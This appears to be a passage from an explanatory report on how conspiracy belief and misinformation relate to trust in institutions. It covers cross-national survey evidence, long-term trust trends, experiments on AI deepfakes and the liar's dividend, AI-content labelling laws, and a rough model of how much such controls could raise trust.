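Corruption may also change which people believe conspiracy theories. In two of Alper's four studies, less educated people believed more of them, but only in countries with low corruption. The other two did not show this. According to a later summary, Alper and Imhoff (2023), in *Suspecting Foul Play When It Is Objectively There*, found that political ideology was related to conspiracy belief only in the less corrupt of 23 countries. Where officials often do conspire, people of all kinds may suspect them. Stockemer and Bordeleau (2025) surveyed eight countries and found that similar traits predicted conspiracy belief in the Western countries and Brazil, but not always in Lebanon, Morocco and South Africa. Results from panel surveys in Germany or the United States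 may therefore not hold in much of the world.

### Why a few dozen countries cannot settle the direction

Corruption is one of several proposed explanations. In 2022 Hornsey and Pearson, in *Cross-national differences in willingness to believe conspiracy theories*, reviewed the research and concluded that belief is higher in countries that are more corrupt, poorer and more collectivist (putting more weight on the group than on the individual). Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues then surveyed 6,723 people in 36 countries for *Multinational data show that conspiracy beliefs are associated with the perception (and reality) of poor national economic performance* (2023). Siemiątkowski and his co-authors took their 36-country data from this survey and linked conspiracy belief to a lack of freedom. The same data therefore support both the economic explanation and the political one, because countries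 with weak economies also tend to be less free.

Suppose that corruption and freedom correlate at −0.9 across countries. To tell which of the two matters, researchers have to rely on the few countries that break the pattern, such as free but corrupt ones. Compared with a case where the two are uncorrelated, the margin of error on each estimate grows by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3. Offsetting this would take about 5.3 times as many countries, or 190 of the world's roughly 195 instead of 36.

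A survey of 44,458 people in 52 countries gives 52 national averages, and interviewing another 44,000 people would only make those averages more precise. Neighbours such as Denmark, Norway and Sweden also share so much history that they hardly count as three separate tests. The published figures for the 36 countries imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 between a country's freedom and its average conspiracy belief. With so few countries, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7.

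Even a perfect correlation between corruption and suspicion would not show which causes the other. Corruption could make citizens suspicious, but suspicious citizens could also elect an outsider who promises to take on the establishment and then shuts down the audit office, allowing more corruption. A history of dictatorship could have produced both. A survey taken at one moment could not distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to follow many countries while corruption changed for reasons unrelated to public opinion, which is difficult because corruption usually changes slowly.

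National conditions also explain less of the variation in belief between individuals than of the variation between countries. Cordonier, Cafiero and Bronner (2021), in *Why are conspiracy theories more successful in some countries than in others?*, report that democracy, unemployment and perceived corruption explain more than 70% of the variation between 22 countries. But in the 36-country survey, only about 8% of the variation in belief was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. If the same were true of the 22 countries, those three factors would explain only about 6% of the differences between individuals.

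The share of variation in belief that lies between countries can be larger for particular claims. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* (López-Navarro and Santos-Requejo, 2025) used a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries and territories. Its figures imply that about a quarter of the variation in two conspiracy beliefs about science lay between countries. People who mistrusted scientists believed these claims more, but mistrustful people believed them less in more democratic countries than in less democratic ones. This suggests that national conditions affect how far distrust turns into false belief, although it is also a comparison at a single point in time.

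### When countries and individuals show opposite patterns

A pattern among countries does not necessarily hold among the people who live in them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. In this invented example, half the people in each country are relatively distrustful and half are relatively trusting. Trust is scored from 0 to 10, and everyone judges ten false claims.

| Country | Distrustful half | Trusting half | National average |
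|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trust 3, believes 4 claims | Trust 5, believes 2 claims | Trust 4, believes 3 claims |
| B | Trust 5, believes 6 claims | Trust 7, believes 4 claims | Trust 6, believes 5 claims |
| C | Trust 7, believes 8 claims | Trust 9, believes 6 claims | Trust 8, believes 7 claims |

Within each of the three countries, the trusting half believes two fewer false claims than the distrustful half. Between countries the pattern reverses, and people believe two more false claims for every two-point increase in average trust. This could happen if the government of country C controls the broadcasters, which praise it and spread false stories about its opponents. An analyst who saw only the national averages might wrongly conclude that trust makes people gullible. Pooling everyone would also mislead, because it gives a correlation of +0.45 between trust and false beliefs, while the correlation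 within each country is negative.

It is also a mistake to assume that a link between individuals explains the gap between countries. *The "recognition," "belief," and "action" regarding conspiracy theories* (2025) found that, in both the United States and Japan, people who trusted their government more were less likely to believe conspiracy theories. Each step up the trust scale multiplied the odds of belief by 0.44 in the United States and 0.68 in Japan. If one person had a 50% chance of believing, a person one step higher on the scale would have a chance of about 31% in the United States and 40% in Japan. Neither figure shows whether Americans as a whole would believe less if their average trust were higher.

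Boulianne and Humprecht surveyed about 6,300 people in 2019 and 6,000 in 2021. In 2021, Americans and Canadians reported seeing the most misinformation and also had the most trust in the news media, while the French reported the least of both. Across the four national averages, the correlation between reported exposure to misinformation and trust in the news media works out at about 0.86. Among individuals, after adjustment for age, sex, education and political interest, it was 0.08 in the United States and between −0.02 and 0.02 in Canada, France and the United Kingdom. Four countries are too few to rule out chance, but the national pattern barely appears among individuals.

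### Testing the resilience framework

The national pattern also conflicts with the resilience framework of Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, which predicts that people in countries with more trust in the media will report seeing less misinformation. Their comparison of 18 countries supported that prediction. The conflict may mean only that the amount of misinformation people think they see is a poor test of the framework.

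The framework does somewhat better on belief, which is a better test. *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories and Misinformation About COVID-19* grouped countries by their media and political systems. Belgium, Switzerland, Canada and England, which support public media and have parties that tend to compromise, had some of the lowest averages for belief. Belief in misinformation averaged 2.62 in Belgium and 2.75 in Canada, against 3.73 in the United States and 4.91 in the Philippines. But English respondents scored markedly higher than the rest of their group, and New Zealand, which was not in the group, had the lowest average for conspiracy belief.

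Walter and Drochon's study weakens the case further. It found that conspiracy thinking in eight European countries was similar to, or only slightly lower than, the level in the United States, which the framework ranks as the most vulnerable country. A country can thus have partisan media and a weak public broadcaster without its people being much more suspicious than people elsewhere. This does not show whether they believe more of the specific falsehoods in circulation.

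### When perceived exposure rose

Boulianne and Humprecht surveyed different people each year, so their data also show how national averages changed between late 2019 and February 2021. Perceived exposure to misinformation rose in all four countries, from an overall average of 2.09 to 2.33 on a four-point scale. On a five-point scale, average trust in the news media went from 2.30 to 2.29, and average trust in government stayed at 2.19. France had the smallest rise in perceived exposure (0.15) and the largest fall in trust in government (0.08), while in the United Kingdom perceived exposure rose twice as much and trust in government rose slightly.

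Boulianne and Humprecht conclude that perceived exposure does not undermine trust. Their evidence counts against a large effect but cannot exclude a small one. If the Austrian panel estimate held here, the rise in perceived exposure would lower trust by only about 0.02 points, less than the surveys' margin of error. Trust was also changing during those months because of the pandemic itself.

Politics explains some of the pattern among individuals. The positive link between perceived exposure to misinformation and trust in government was strongest on the right, especially among right-wing Americans in 2019, when Trump was president (0.21). By February 2021, just after he left office, it had fallen to 0.09 for this group. Boulianne and Humprecht attribute the link to a conservative tendency to defer to authority, but party loyalty could also produce it. The change of president cannot fully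 explain the drop, because the link also roughly halved among right-wing people in Britain and France, where the governing party had not changed.

The role of party loyalty is clearer in *Have people 'had enough of experts'?* (2024), a survey of 5,000 people in Brazil, Poland, Serbia and the United States in late 2022. Populist leaders had governed all four countries during the pandemic. In Poland and Serbia, where they were still in power, people who voted for populists trusted health authorities and political institutions more than other people did. In Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro had just lost an election, and in the United States, populist voters were more likely to distrust expert institutions. The four governments had also handled the pandemic differently, so who held office may not be the only reason for the difference.

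In the same survey, populist attitudes, such as seeing politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite, were the best predictor of distrust in political institutions in every country. False beliefs about COVID-19 were more closely linked to distrust of scientists, doctors and public health authorities. Similarly, in the Slovak panel, unfounded beliefs predicted later distrust of experts more clearly than later distrust of the government. But the four-country survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether the false beliefs came before the distrust.

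### Trust since the 1950s

Around 1960, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, according to polls compiled by the Pew Research Center. By 1980 only about a quarter did. Trust partly recovered in the 1980s and again after the September 2001 attacks, but fell back both times. In 2024 the figure was 23%, and Thielmann notes that it had been low for more than 15 years. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so nearly all of the net fall came before either.

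False content in general is harder to rule out as a cause of the original collapse in trust, because newspapers, broadcasters and officials also spread falsehoods in the 1960s and 1970s. A simpler explanation is that the government behaved badly. Boulianne and Humprecht cite the political scientist Russell Dalton, who found that trust fell in Canada too and linked both declines to values more critical of authority. Dalton suggests that Americans became less trusting than Canadians because of Watergate and other scandals, racial conflict and the war in Vietnam.

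Trust has changed differently in other democracies. Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues pooled 3,377 surveys of more than five million people in 143 countries, carried out between 1958 and 2019. According to the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), trust in parliament fell by about nine percentage points across democracies between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 13. Trust in parliament was falling in 36 democracies and rising in six.

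The rise in trust in the police is hard to explain if a flood of false content makes people doubt institutions in general. Such a flood should have lowered trust in police forces and civil servants as well as politicians. False content may still lower trust in particular institutions, since false stories attack some more than others. Boulianne and Humprecht cite earlier research by Humprecht, which found that disinformation targeted politicians and political institutions more often than it targeted media outlets.

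The timing of the recent decline in trust does not rule out social media as a partial cause. Trust in parliaments and governments fell steeply after the 2008 financial crash, just as Facebook and smartphones were spreading, so a global average cannot separate the effects of the crash from those of social media. Comparing regions helps a little. Trust showed no apparent decline in Asia and the Pacific, and in Latin America it kept rising until about 2014. In Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Ecuador and New Zealand, trust in representative institutions rose. People in all these places took up social media, so it does not lower trust everywhere. It may still lower trust where governments perform badly, as mobile internet did.

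Trust in non-elected institutions has not risen everywhere either. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* reports that trust in the legal system has fallen in many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America, and more recently in the United States. These later falls happened in the social media era, and the earlier collapse of trust in Washington is not evidence of what caused them.

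### Has conspiracy belief risen?

If false content online were persuading large numbers of people, surveys should show more believers than in the past. Most Americans think belief has increased. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) cites polls in which 73% said conspiracy theories were "out of control" and 77% blamed social media and the internet for their spread.

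Uscinski and his co-authors repeated old survey questions, in their original wording, to see whether Americans' belief in conspiracy theories had changed. They compared 46 beliefs over periods from seven months to 55 years. Seven became more common, 22 did not change significantly and 17 became less common. The share who thought the moon landings were faked rose from 6% in 1995 to 10% in 2021, while belief in a conspiracy behind the killing of Martin Luther King fell from 59% in 1981 to 33%. During the pandemic, belief that the virus was being used to install tracking devices in people fell from 18% to 12% within a year, and belief that the number of deaths had been exaggerated rose from 29% to 36%.

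Results from Europe were similar. Between 2016 and 2018, the researchers tracked up to six conspiracy theories in each of six countries, which gave 35 comparisons. Belief rose significantly in one, fell in seven and did not change significantly in 27. In the United States, scores on a general scale of conspiracy thinking, which covers beliefs such as that secret plots control much of our lives, were slightly lower in May 2021 than in October 2012.

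The choice of questions may have biased the results toward a decline. Pollsters tend to ask about a theory when it is in the news, and interest in most theories fades. Repeating old questions would then show a decline even if new theories were drawing more believers than ever. To test this, Uscinski and colleagues compared how popular each theory was when a pollster first asked about it, and found that newer theories were less popular at that point. This only partly rules out the bias, because pollsters in earlier decades asked about few theories and probably picked the most famous.

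Opposite changes could also have cancelled out, for example if Republicans became more suspicious and Democrats less so. The researchers acknowledge that people drawn to conspiracy theories may have stopped answering polls.

Flat belief is compatible with the view that distrust comes first, because trust in the US government was also low and fairly steady in the years covered by the general scale, so that view wouldn't predict a rise in belief. The period when trust collapsed would be a better test. A fall from three-quarters of the public trusting the government to one-quarter is a shift of about 1.35 SD if trust follows a bell curve. If each SD of lost trust raised false belief by 0.3 SD, as in the loop example, a theory that half the public believed at the start would end up believed by about 66%.

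Only two of the 46 questions go back far enough to check. The share of Americans who thought others were involved in the assassination of President Kennedy rose from 50% in 1966 to 56% in 2021, about 10 points short of that prediction. The share who believed in a national conspiracy to kill police officers fell from 44% in 1970 to 16%. Events shape both beliefs, and two questions cannot show how the loss of trust affected false belief in general, but they make it hard to argue that it raised every kind of conspiracy belief.

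Williams, Ling and colleagues (*People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, 2024) surveyed 498 Australians and New Zealanders about ten theories every month, but only from March to September 2021. Average agreement rose by 0.003 points a month on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from no change. Even the top of the margin of error would be a rise of only about 0.1 points a year. Stable differences between people accounted for 91% of the variation. The sample was young and well educated and included few conservatives, so it may have missed groups whose beliefs were changing.

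None of these long series covers the period since generative AI became widely available. The pooled trust data end in 2019 and the repeated conspiracy questions in 2021. The OECD's 2026 survey measured current trust and found that slightly more people distrusted their national government than trusted it. But its results can't be used to separate the effect of AI-generated content from the effects of inflation, wars or changes of government over the same years.

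## What AI-generated fakes do to trust

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to seem genuine. Suppose Jana sees a deepfake of the health minister admitting to hidden vaccine deaths. If she believes it, her trust in the ministry falls, as it would after any other false accusation. But deepfakes can also cause general doubt, even in people who have never seen one. Once Jana knows how easy they are to make, she may doubt real footage of the minister and trust the people who publish it less. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts feared both effects.

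### How common AI-made falsehoods are, and whether they persuade more

About one in seven of the false stories that European fact-checkers investigate now involves AI. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which pools the work of fact-checking organisations across Europe, counted 252 articles about AI-made or AI-altered content among 1,605 fact-checks in December 2025, or about 16%, a record at the time (*AI-generated disinformation is on the rise*, 2026). The share dropped in May 2026, then rose by four percentage points to 15% (210 of 1,361), according to EDMO's July report.

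These are shares of what fact-checkers chose to investigate, which may differ from what people see. Much of the content also has little to do with institutions. EDMO thinks the latest rise probably came from a trend for AI-generated, often sexualised videos of football fans during the men's World Cup.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examines 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. Most either impersonated a person or group or showed an invented event. Together they had tens of millions of views, which is a lot for 112 items but averages roughly one view per person, or fewer, in a country of nearly 70 million.

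AI-written text is much more common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated copying contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year. The estimate covers both true and false text, so it doesn't show how much false content AI produces.

It is less clear whether AI makes falsehoods more persuasive. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compares AI-made and other misleading posts among 82,076 that users of X had flagged between January 2023 and January 2025. The AI-made posts were more likely to go viral but slightly less believable. However, a language model rated believability, so the comparison doesn't show what readers believed. AI video has also improved a lot since then. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno,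 2024) reviews earlier research, which is also mixed. Some researchers question whether deepfakes persuade people more than false text does, while one study suggests that video changes beliefs more effectively.

### A picture quiz for newspaper readers

The best evidence on general doubt comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 readers, about 94% of them subscribers, took a short picture quiz.

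A random half of the participants saw three pairs of pictures, each with a real photograph and an AI-generated one. They had to say whether the left picture, the right one, both or neither was AI-generated. The other half saw three pairs of real photographs, including the originals of the AI versions, and had to say which countries they came from. Both groups spent about four minutes on similar pictures.

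Readers who had to spot the AI pictures got 28% of the answers right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The comparison group got 88% right. In that group, readers who found their quiz hard were no more worried about misinformation, and trusted SZ no less, than those who found it easy. This suggests that struggling with a quiz doesn't by itself make people more suspicious.

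The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 SD, although most readers were already near the top of the scale. It also lowered trust in all six news sources the researchers asked about: SZ itself, Germany's public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, Instagram, TikTok and X.

In their July 2026 presentation, Campante and colleagues put the fall in trust at 0.05 SD, while the 2025 working paper of the same title gives 0.1 SD. The first figure probably describes trust in a single source and the second an index averaging all six, since the detailed results in the presentation imply a fall of 0.04 to 0.07 SD for each source and about 0.09 SD for the index. Averaging cancels some of the random variation in people's answers, which makes the SD smaller, so the same fall in points is larger relative to it. Either way, the loss is small. Trust in SZ averaged 2.91 out of 3 in the comparison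 group and was about 0.02 points lower among those who took the AI quiz.

Even so, the readers who trusted SZ slightly less used it more. The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to their activity on SZ's website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had tried to spot AI pictures made 2.5% more daily visits than the comparison group, which adds up to about one extra visit for every three readers. After about five days, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

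After five months, the share of readers still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI-quiz group, where about a third fewer had cancelled. That difference is roughly 35 people out of 3,000, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. The gap kept growing long after the extra visits had faded, which is surprising for a four-minute quiz. The amount readers said they would pay for news did not change.

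In February 2026, Campante and colleagues ran a follow-up survey with a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern about misinformation (−0.017 SD). The margin of error excludes anything close to the original 0.31 SD, so the worry seems to have worn off within a year, though the change of sample makes the comparison less reliable. They also found no effect on trust, but for every source except SZ, the margin of error includes a loss as large as the original one.

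The same team has run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). In September 2025 they planned to divide about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three groups. One would receive an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, another a link to an ordinary SZ story, and the third no email. The researchers do not seem to have published the results. The trial could show whether the effect on subscriptions is real, but the registration lists only browsing and subscribing as main outcomes, so it may not show what happened to trust.

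### How trust can fall while demand rises

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a model in which readers want accurate information and use a source less if its reports contain larger errors, measured by variance (the average squared distance between a report and the truth). Generative AI adds Δ to the variance of every source, because any of them might pass on a fake, but an outlet that checks its material well limits the increase to αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Its reports still become less accurate, so readers have reason to trust it less than before, but its competitors' reports lose more accuracy.

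Suppose a newspaper starts with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with a variance of 4, and fakes then add Δ = 4. Suppose also that a reader divides her time between the two in proportion to 1 ÷ variance, a simple rule chosen for this example.

| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Newspaper's share of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Fakes affect both equally | 5 | 8 | 62% |
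| The newspaper lets through a tenth (α = 0.1) | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

In the last row, the newspaper is less accurate than before, yet the reader gives it a larger share of her time. Under this rule, its share grows only if α is smaller than the ratio of the two starting variances, which is 1/4 here. An outlet that checked its pictures only slightly more carefully than social media does would lose readers.

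The distrust-first account predicts that people who lose trust in established news will turn to alternative sources. SZ's readers did the opposite, probably because almost all of them already trusted SZ far more than social media. In the model, a reader's response depends on how accurate they think each source is. If Jana thinks that her favourite video channel checks its facts and that newspapers don't, a scare about deepfakes could make her rely on the channel more. The SZ experiment included too few people like her to test this.

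Mentioning AI may also matter more than using AI pictures. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 2,870 British adults, found that replacing a news photograph with a matching AI image hardly changed demand for the outlet's newsletter, and that readers were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

### Politicians who call real evidence fake

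Doubt about recordings helps people whom a real recording would incriminate. Suppose Jana thinks there is a 10% chance that the minister rigged the mask contract, and then a recording of the minister doing so appears. When recordings were hard to forge, she might have expected one to surface for 10% of guilty ministers and 0.1% of innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the recording would have raised her belief to about 92%. If forgery is now so easy that 5% of ministers face a fake recording, whether guilty or not, it raises her belief to only 24%:

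P(guilty, given a recording) = (0.10 × 0.145) ÷ (0.10 × 0.145 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.24

Here 0.145 is the chance that a guilty minister faces a real recording, a forged one or both.

Guilty politicians can exploit doubt about whether recordings are real by claiming that a genuine one is a deepfake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Outsiders can find such claims hard to judge. *CivicBench* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-made political video, cites a September 2025 Associated Press story in which Trump said that a video of objects flying out of a White House window was made with AI, after his team had indicated that it was real.

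Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The other participants saw no response.

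Among participants who read the story as text, the statement about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 SD, and the statement blaming opponents raised it by 0.21 SD. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the statements. Claims that a video was a deepfake raised support in only one of four tests, by 0.14 SD, when the statement blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections.

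The politicians' gains didn't always depend on people disbelieving the story. In three experiments, the claims had no measurable effect on belief in the scandal. In the last experiment, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician had "really said" the words. Among people who saw no response, 44% believed so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw the claims.

The remaining experiment compared the claim of misinformation with other replies. The claim won 0.10 SD more support than an apology, but its 0.06 SD advantage over a plain denial could be due to chance. The liar's dividend may therefore be mostly the ordinary benefit of denying an accusation, which politicians had long before AI. The claims also did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower after the claim than after an apology, but it was similarly low after a plain denial, most likely because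 apologising confirms what the journalists reported.

The researchers removed news logos from the videos so that people would react to the politician rather than the outlet. Outside an experiment, people could also consider who published the story, so a false denial might be less effective when they trust the outlet.

A newer experiment suggests that genuine video may no longer protect against such claims. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They were asked to imagine that people online were calling the politician drunk, then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the claim rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7,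 compared with 3.0 after the apology, and were more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video.

However, apologising means admitting the offence, and nobody in this experiment saw the video without a response. Some of the gap must come from the damage done by apologising. The researchers also estimate that only about a sixth of the effect came from people thinking the video was fake. Trust in the media was about the same in both groups, although people who judged the video to be manipulated tended to trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20). Their distrust could be a cause or a result of that judgement.

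#### Two recordings in Sudan

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) compares the most-liked replies to two posts on X about Sudan, one sharing a deepfake and the other falsely claiming that a recording was one. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-made recording in which the head of Sudan's army appeared to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing but authentic recording was AI-generated. Of 105 replies, 1.9% accepted this claim and 91% rejected it.

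The people replying were right both times, but often for reasons unrelated to the recordings. Among the reasons for distrusting the fake, 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives and only 10% mentioned AI. Some people thought the voice was real and defended what it said. Many of Ardol's critics, by contrast, argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices and local slang. That argument will weaken as AI improves. The most-liked replies to two posts can't represent Sudanese opinion, but they fit the view that people judge a recording largely by whether they already trust the person sharing it.

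### Warnings and lessons

Warnings about AI fakes can themselves spread doubt. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 897 Canadians in November 2023 to watch a two-minute video about making fake political news with AI, a similar video about making art with AI, or no video. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four that the researchers had made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

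People who had seen the video about fake news were about 4 percentage points more likely to call an item false. The increase was about the same for genuine items as for fake ones, and they were no better at telling the two apart. Participants overall did little better than chance, with a detection score equivalent to being right about 53% of the time. The art video had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

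The harm such a warning does depends on how much of the news is false. Suppose a reader sees 100 items, 5 of them false, as Acerbi and co-authors assumed in their simulation. If the warning makes her reject 4% more of everything, she wrongly dismisses 3.8 extra true items and correctly dismisses 0.2 extra false ones. If half the items were false, as in the Canadian experiment, those two numbers would be equal. Tulin and colleagues asked only about individual items, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a warning also lowers trust in news organisations. In the SZ experiment, trust in news organisations did fall, but only slightly.

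Lessons in spotting fakes have done better than general warnings. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compares five short lessons, including written tips, visual examples, a game, and practice with feedback, in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved detection of deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without making people doubt real ones. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, also found that tips on technique improved detection.

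Such skills may not last, because many tips describe visible flaws that newer AI systems no longer produce. *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,361 people in Switzerland, in which participants struggled to identify high-quality deepfakes from the visual details of ten-second clips. People taught to look for flaws could become more confident in fakes that lack them.

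## Would better controls on AI-generated content restore trust?

Visible flaws in AI-made images are disappearing, so lawmakers now require companies to mark AI content when their systems create it. Officials often justify this as a way to protect trust. When the European Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling in June 2026, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that "Transparency is how we protect trust" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *European Commission published the final Code of Practice*, 2026). Protecting trust is a more modest aim than restoring it, because controls could keep new fakes from doing further damage without bringing back the trust that people have already lost.

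### The controls and what they act on

A label is a visible notice, such as "AI-generated" under a picture. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content that software can detect. A provenance record is attached to a file and shows where it came from and how it was edited. Records that follow the widely used C2PA standard carry a digital signature, which shows who vouches for them. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) points out that these records do not establish that the content is true. Detection tools look for such marks or estimate from the content itself whether AI made it. Platforms can also remove content, and newsrooms can disclose how they used AI in a story.

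Removing false content reduces exposure to it. A warning that a post is misleading can make people who still see the post less likely to believe it. The label "AI-generated" does neither directly, because it describes how a picture was made, not whether it is accurate. An AI image can illustrate a true story, and people can write false stories without AI. If readers treat all AI content as misinformation, the label might even make them think they see more misinformation. Watermarks and provenance records don't affect beliefs until an app displays them or someone checks them.

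### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must also clearly disclose that they used it. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that content in circulation before August needs no mark, and that the Commission's code of practice is voluntary.

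Companies that fail to mark their output face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Enforcement is only beginning. Poland opened the first national enforcement office on 28 October, and the EU is still writing common technical standards for the marks, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026).

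China acted earlier. In March 2025, four agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued their *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence*, which took effect that September. It requires visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

India's rules cover AI-made audio, images and video, but not text. They took effect on 20 February 2026 and require clear labels and permanent metadata (Business Today, *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns*, 2026). Platforms must also remove content within three hours when the authorities demand it (Hairsine, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, 2026).

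California's AI Transparency Act, which became operative on 2 August 2026, required large AI companies to put a hidden provenance mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking content. An amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. It keeps the hidden mark and the free tool, extends both requirements to AI companies of any size, and drops the visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The bill's text states that conflicting visible and hidden information is "detrimental to trust" (CalMatters, 2026). Large online platforms take on further duties on 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones do so a year later, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

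Most of these duties fall on AI companies and platforms. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that news organisations largely decide for themselves what to disclose.

What people see may change slowly. According to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, websites are expected to "look much the same" while hidden marks on AI-generated content spread. Platforms also often fail to label content that already carries such marks. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 61% of test uploads with standard provenance signals received a label. Platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified on topics posing risks to society.

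### What each explanation predicts

If the controls work well, and people see and believe much less AI-made false content, the four explanations for the link between distrust and false belief lead to these predictions.

| Explanation | False belief | Trust | What else would be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust produces false belief | Falls, but least among the most distrustful, who ignore labels and find the claims elsewhere | Unchanged | Institutions that behave better and can show it |
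| False content produces distrust | Falls | Rises, if trust recovers when false beliefs fade | Action on falsehoods made without AI, including politicians' claims |
| Each produces the other | Falls, then slightly further as trust rises | Rises | Better conduct and less false content together |
| A common cause produces both | Falls | Unchanged | Action on the cause, such as hardship or party leaders who attack institutions |

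Under every explanation, better controls would reduce false belief because people would see fewer false stories. The explanations differ on whether trust would rise, so a government that reports fewer believers in vaccine myths has not shown that its controls raised trust.

The table's first row also implies that the type of control matters. If distrust comes first, labels should do least for the people who hold the most false beliefs, because a label works only if the reader accepts it. Removal does not depend on the reader's acceptance, but it would work only until those people found the same claim on another site.

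### How much trust could rise

The loop model gives a rough idea of how much trust could improve. As before, a (the effect of false belief on trust) is 0.1 and b (the effect of trust on false belief) is 0.3. Suppose removing all the false content that matters would directly lower average false belief by one SD. This is a generous assumption, because the average person would then hold fewer false beliefs than about 84% of people do now.

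Suppose also that AI makes a quarter of that content and that controls halve AI's part. They then remove an eighth of the total, which directly lowers false belief by 0.125 SD:

Rise in trust = a × 0.125 ÷ (1 − ab) = 0.0125 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.013 SD

False belief falls by about 0.13 standard deviations (SD), ten times as much as trust rises. If answers to a 0-to-10 trust question have an SD of about 2.5 points, the average answer rises by 0.03 points. A trial would need about 94,000 people in each group to detect such a change reliably. The fall in Americans' trust in the federal government since about 1960 is roughly 100 times as large as this rise.

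The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Number | In the example | Lower value | Rise in trust | Higher value | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the false content that matters | 25% | 15% | 0.008 SD | 50% | 0.026 SD |
| Share of AI's false content that controls stop | 50% | 25% | 0.006 SD | 100% | 0.026 SD |
| Direct fall in false belief if all false content vanished | 1 SD | 0.2 SD | 0.003 SD | 1.5 SD | 0.019 SD |
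| a, the effect of false belief on trust | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.041 SD |
| b, the effect of trust on false belief | 0.3 | 0 | 0.013 SD | 0.9 | 0.014 SD |

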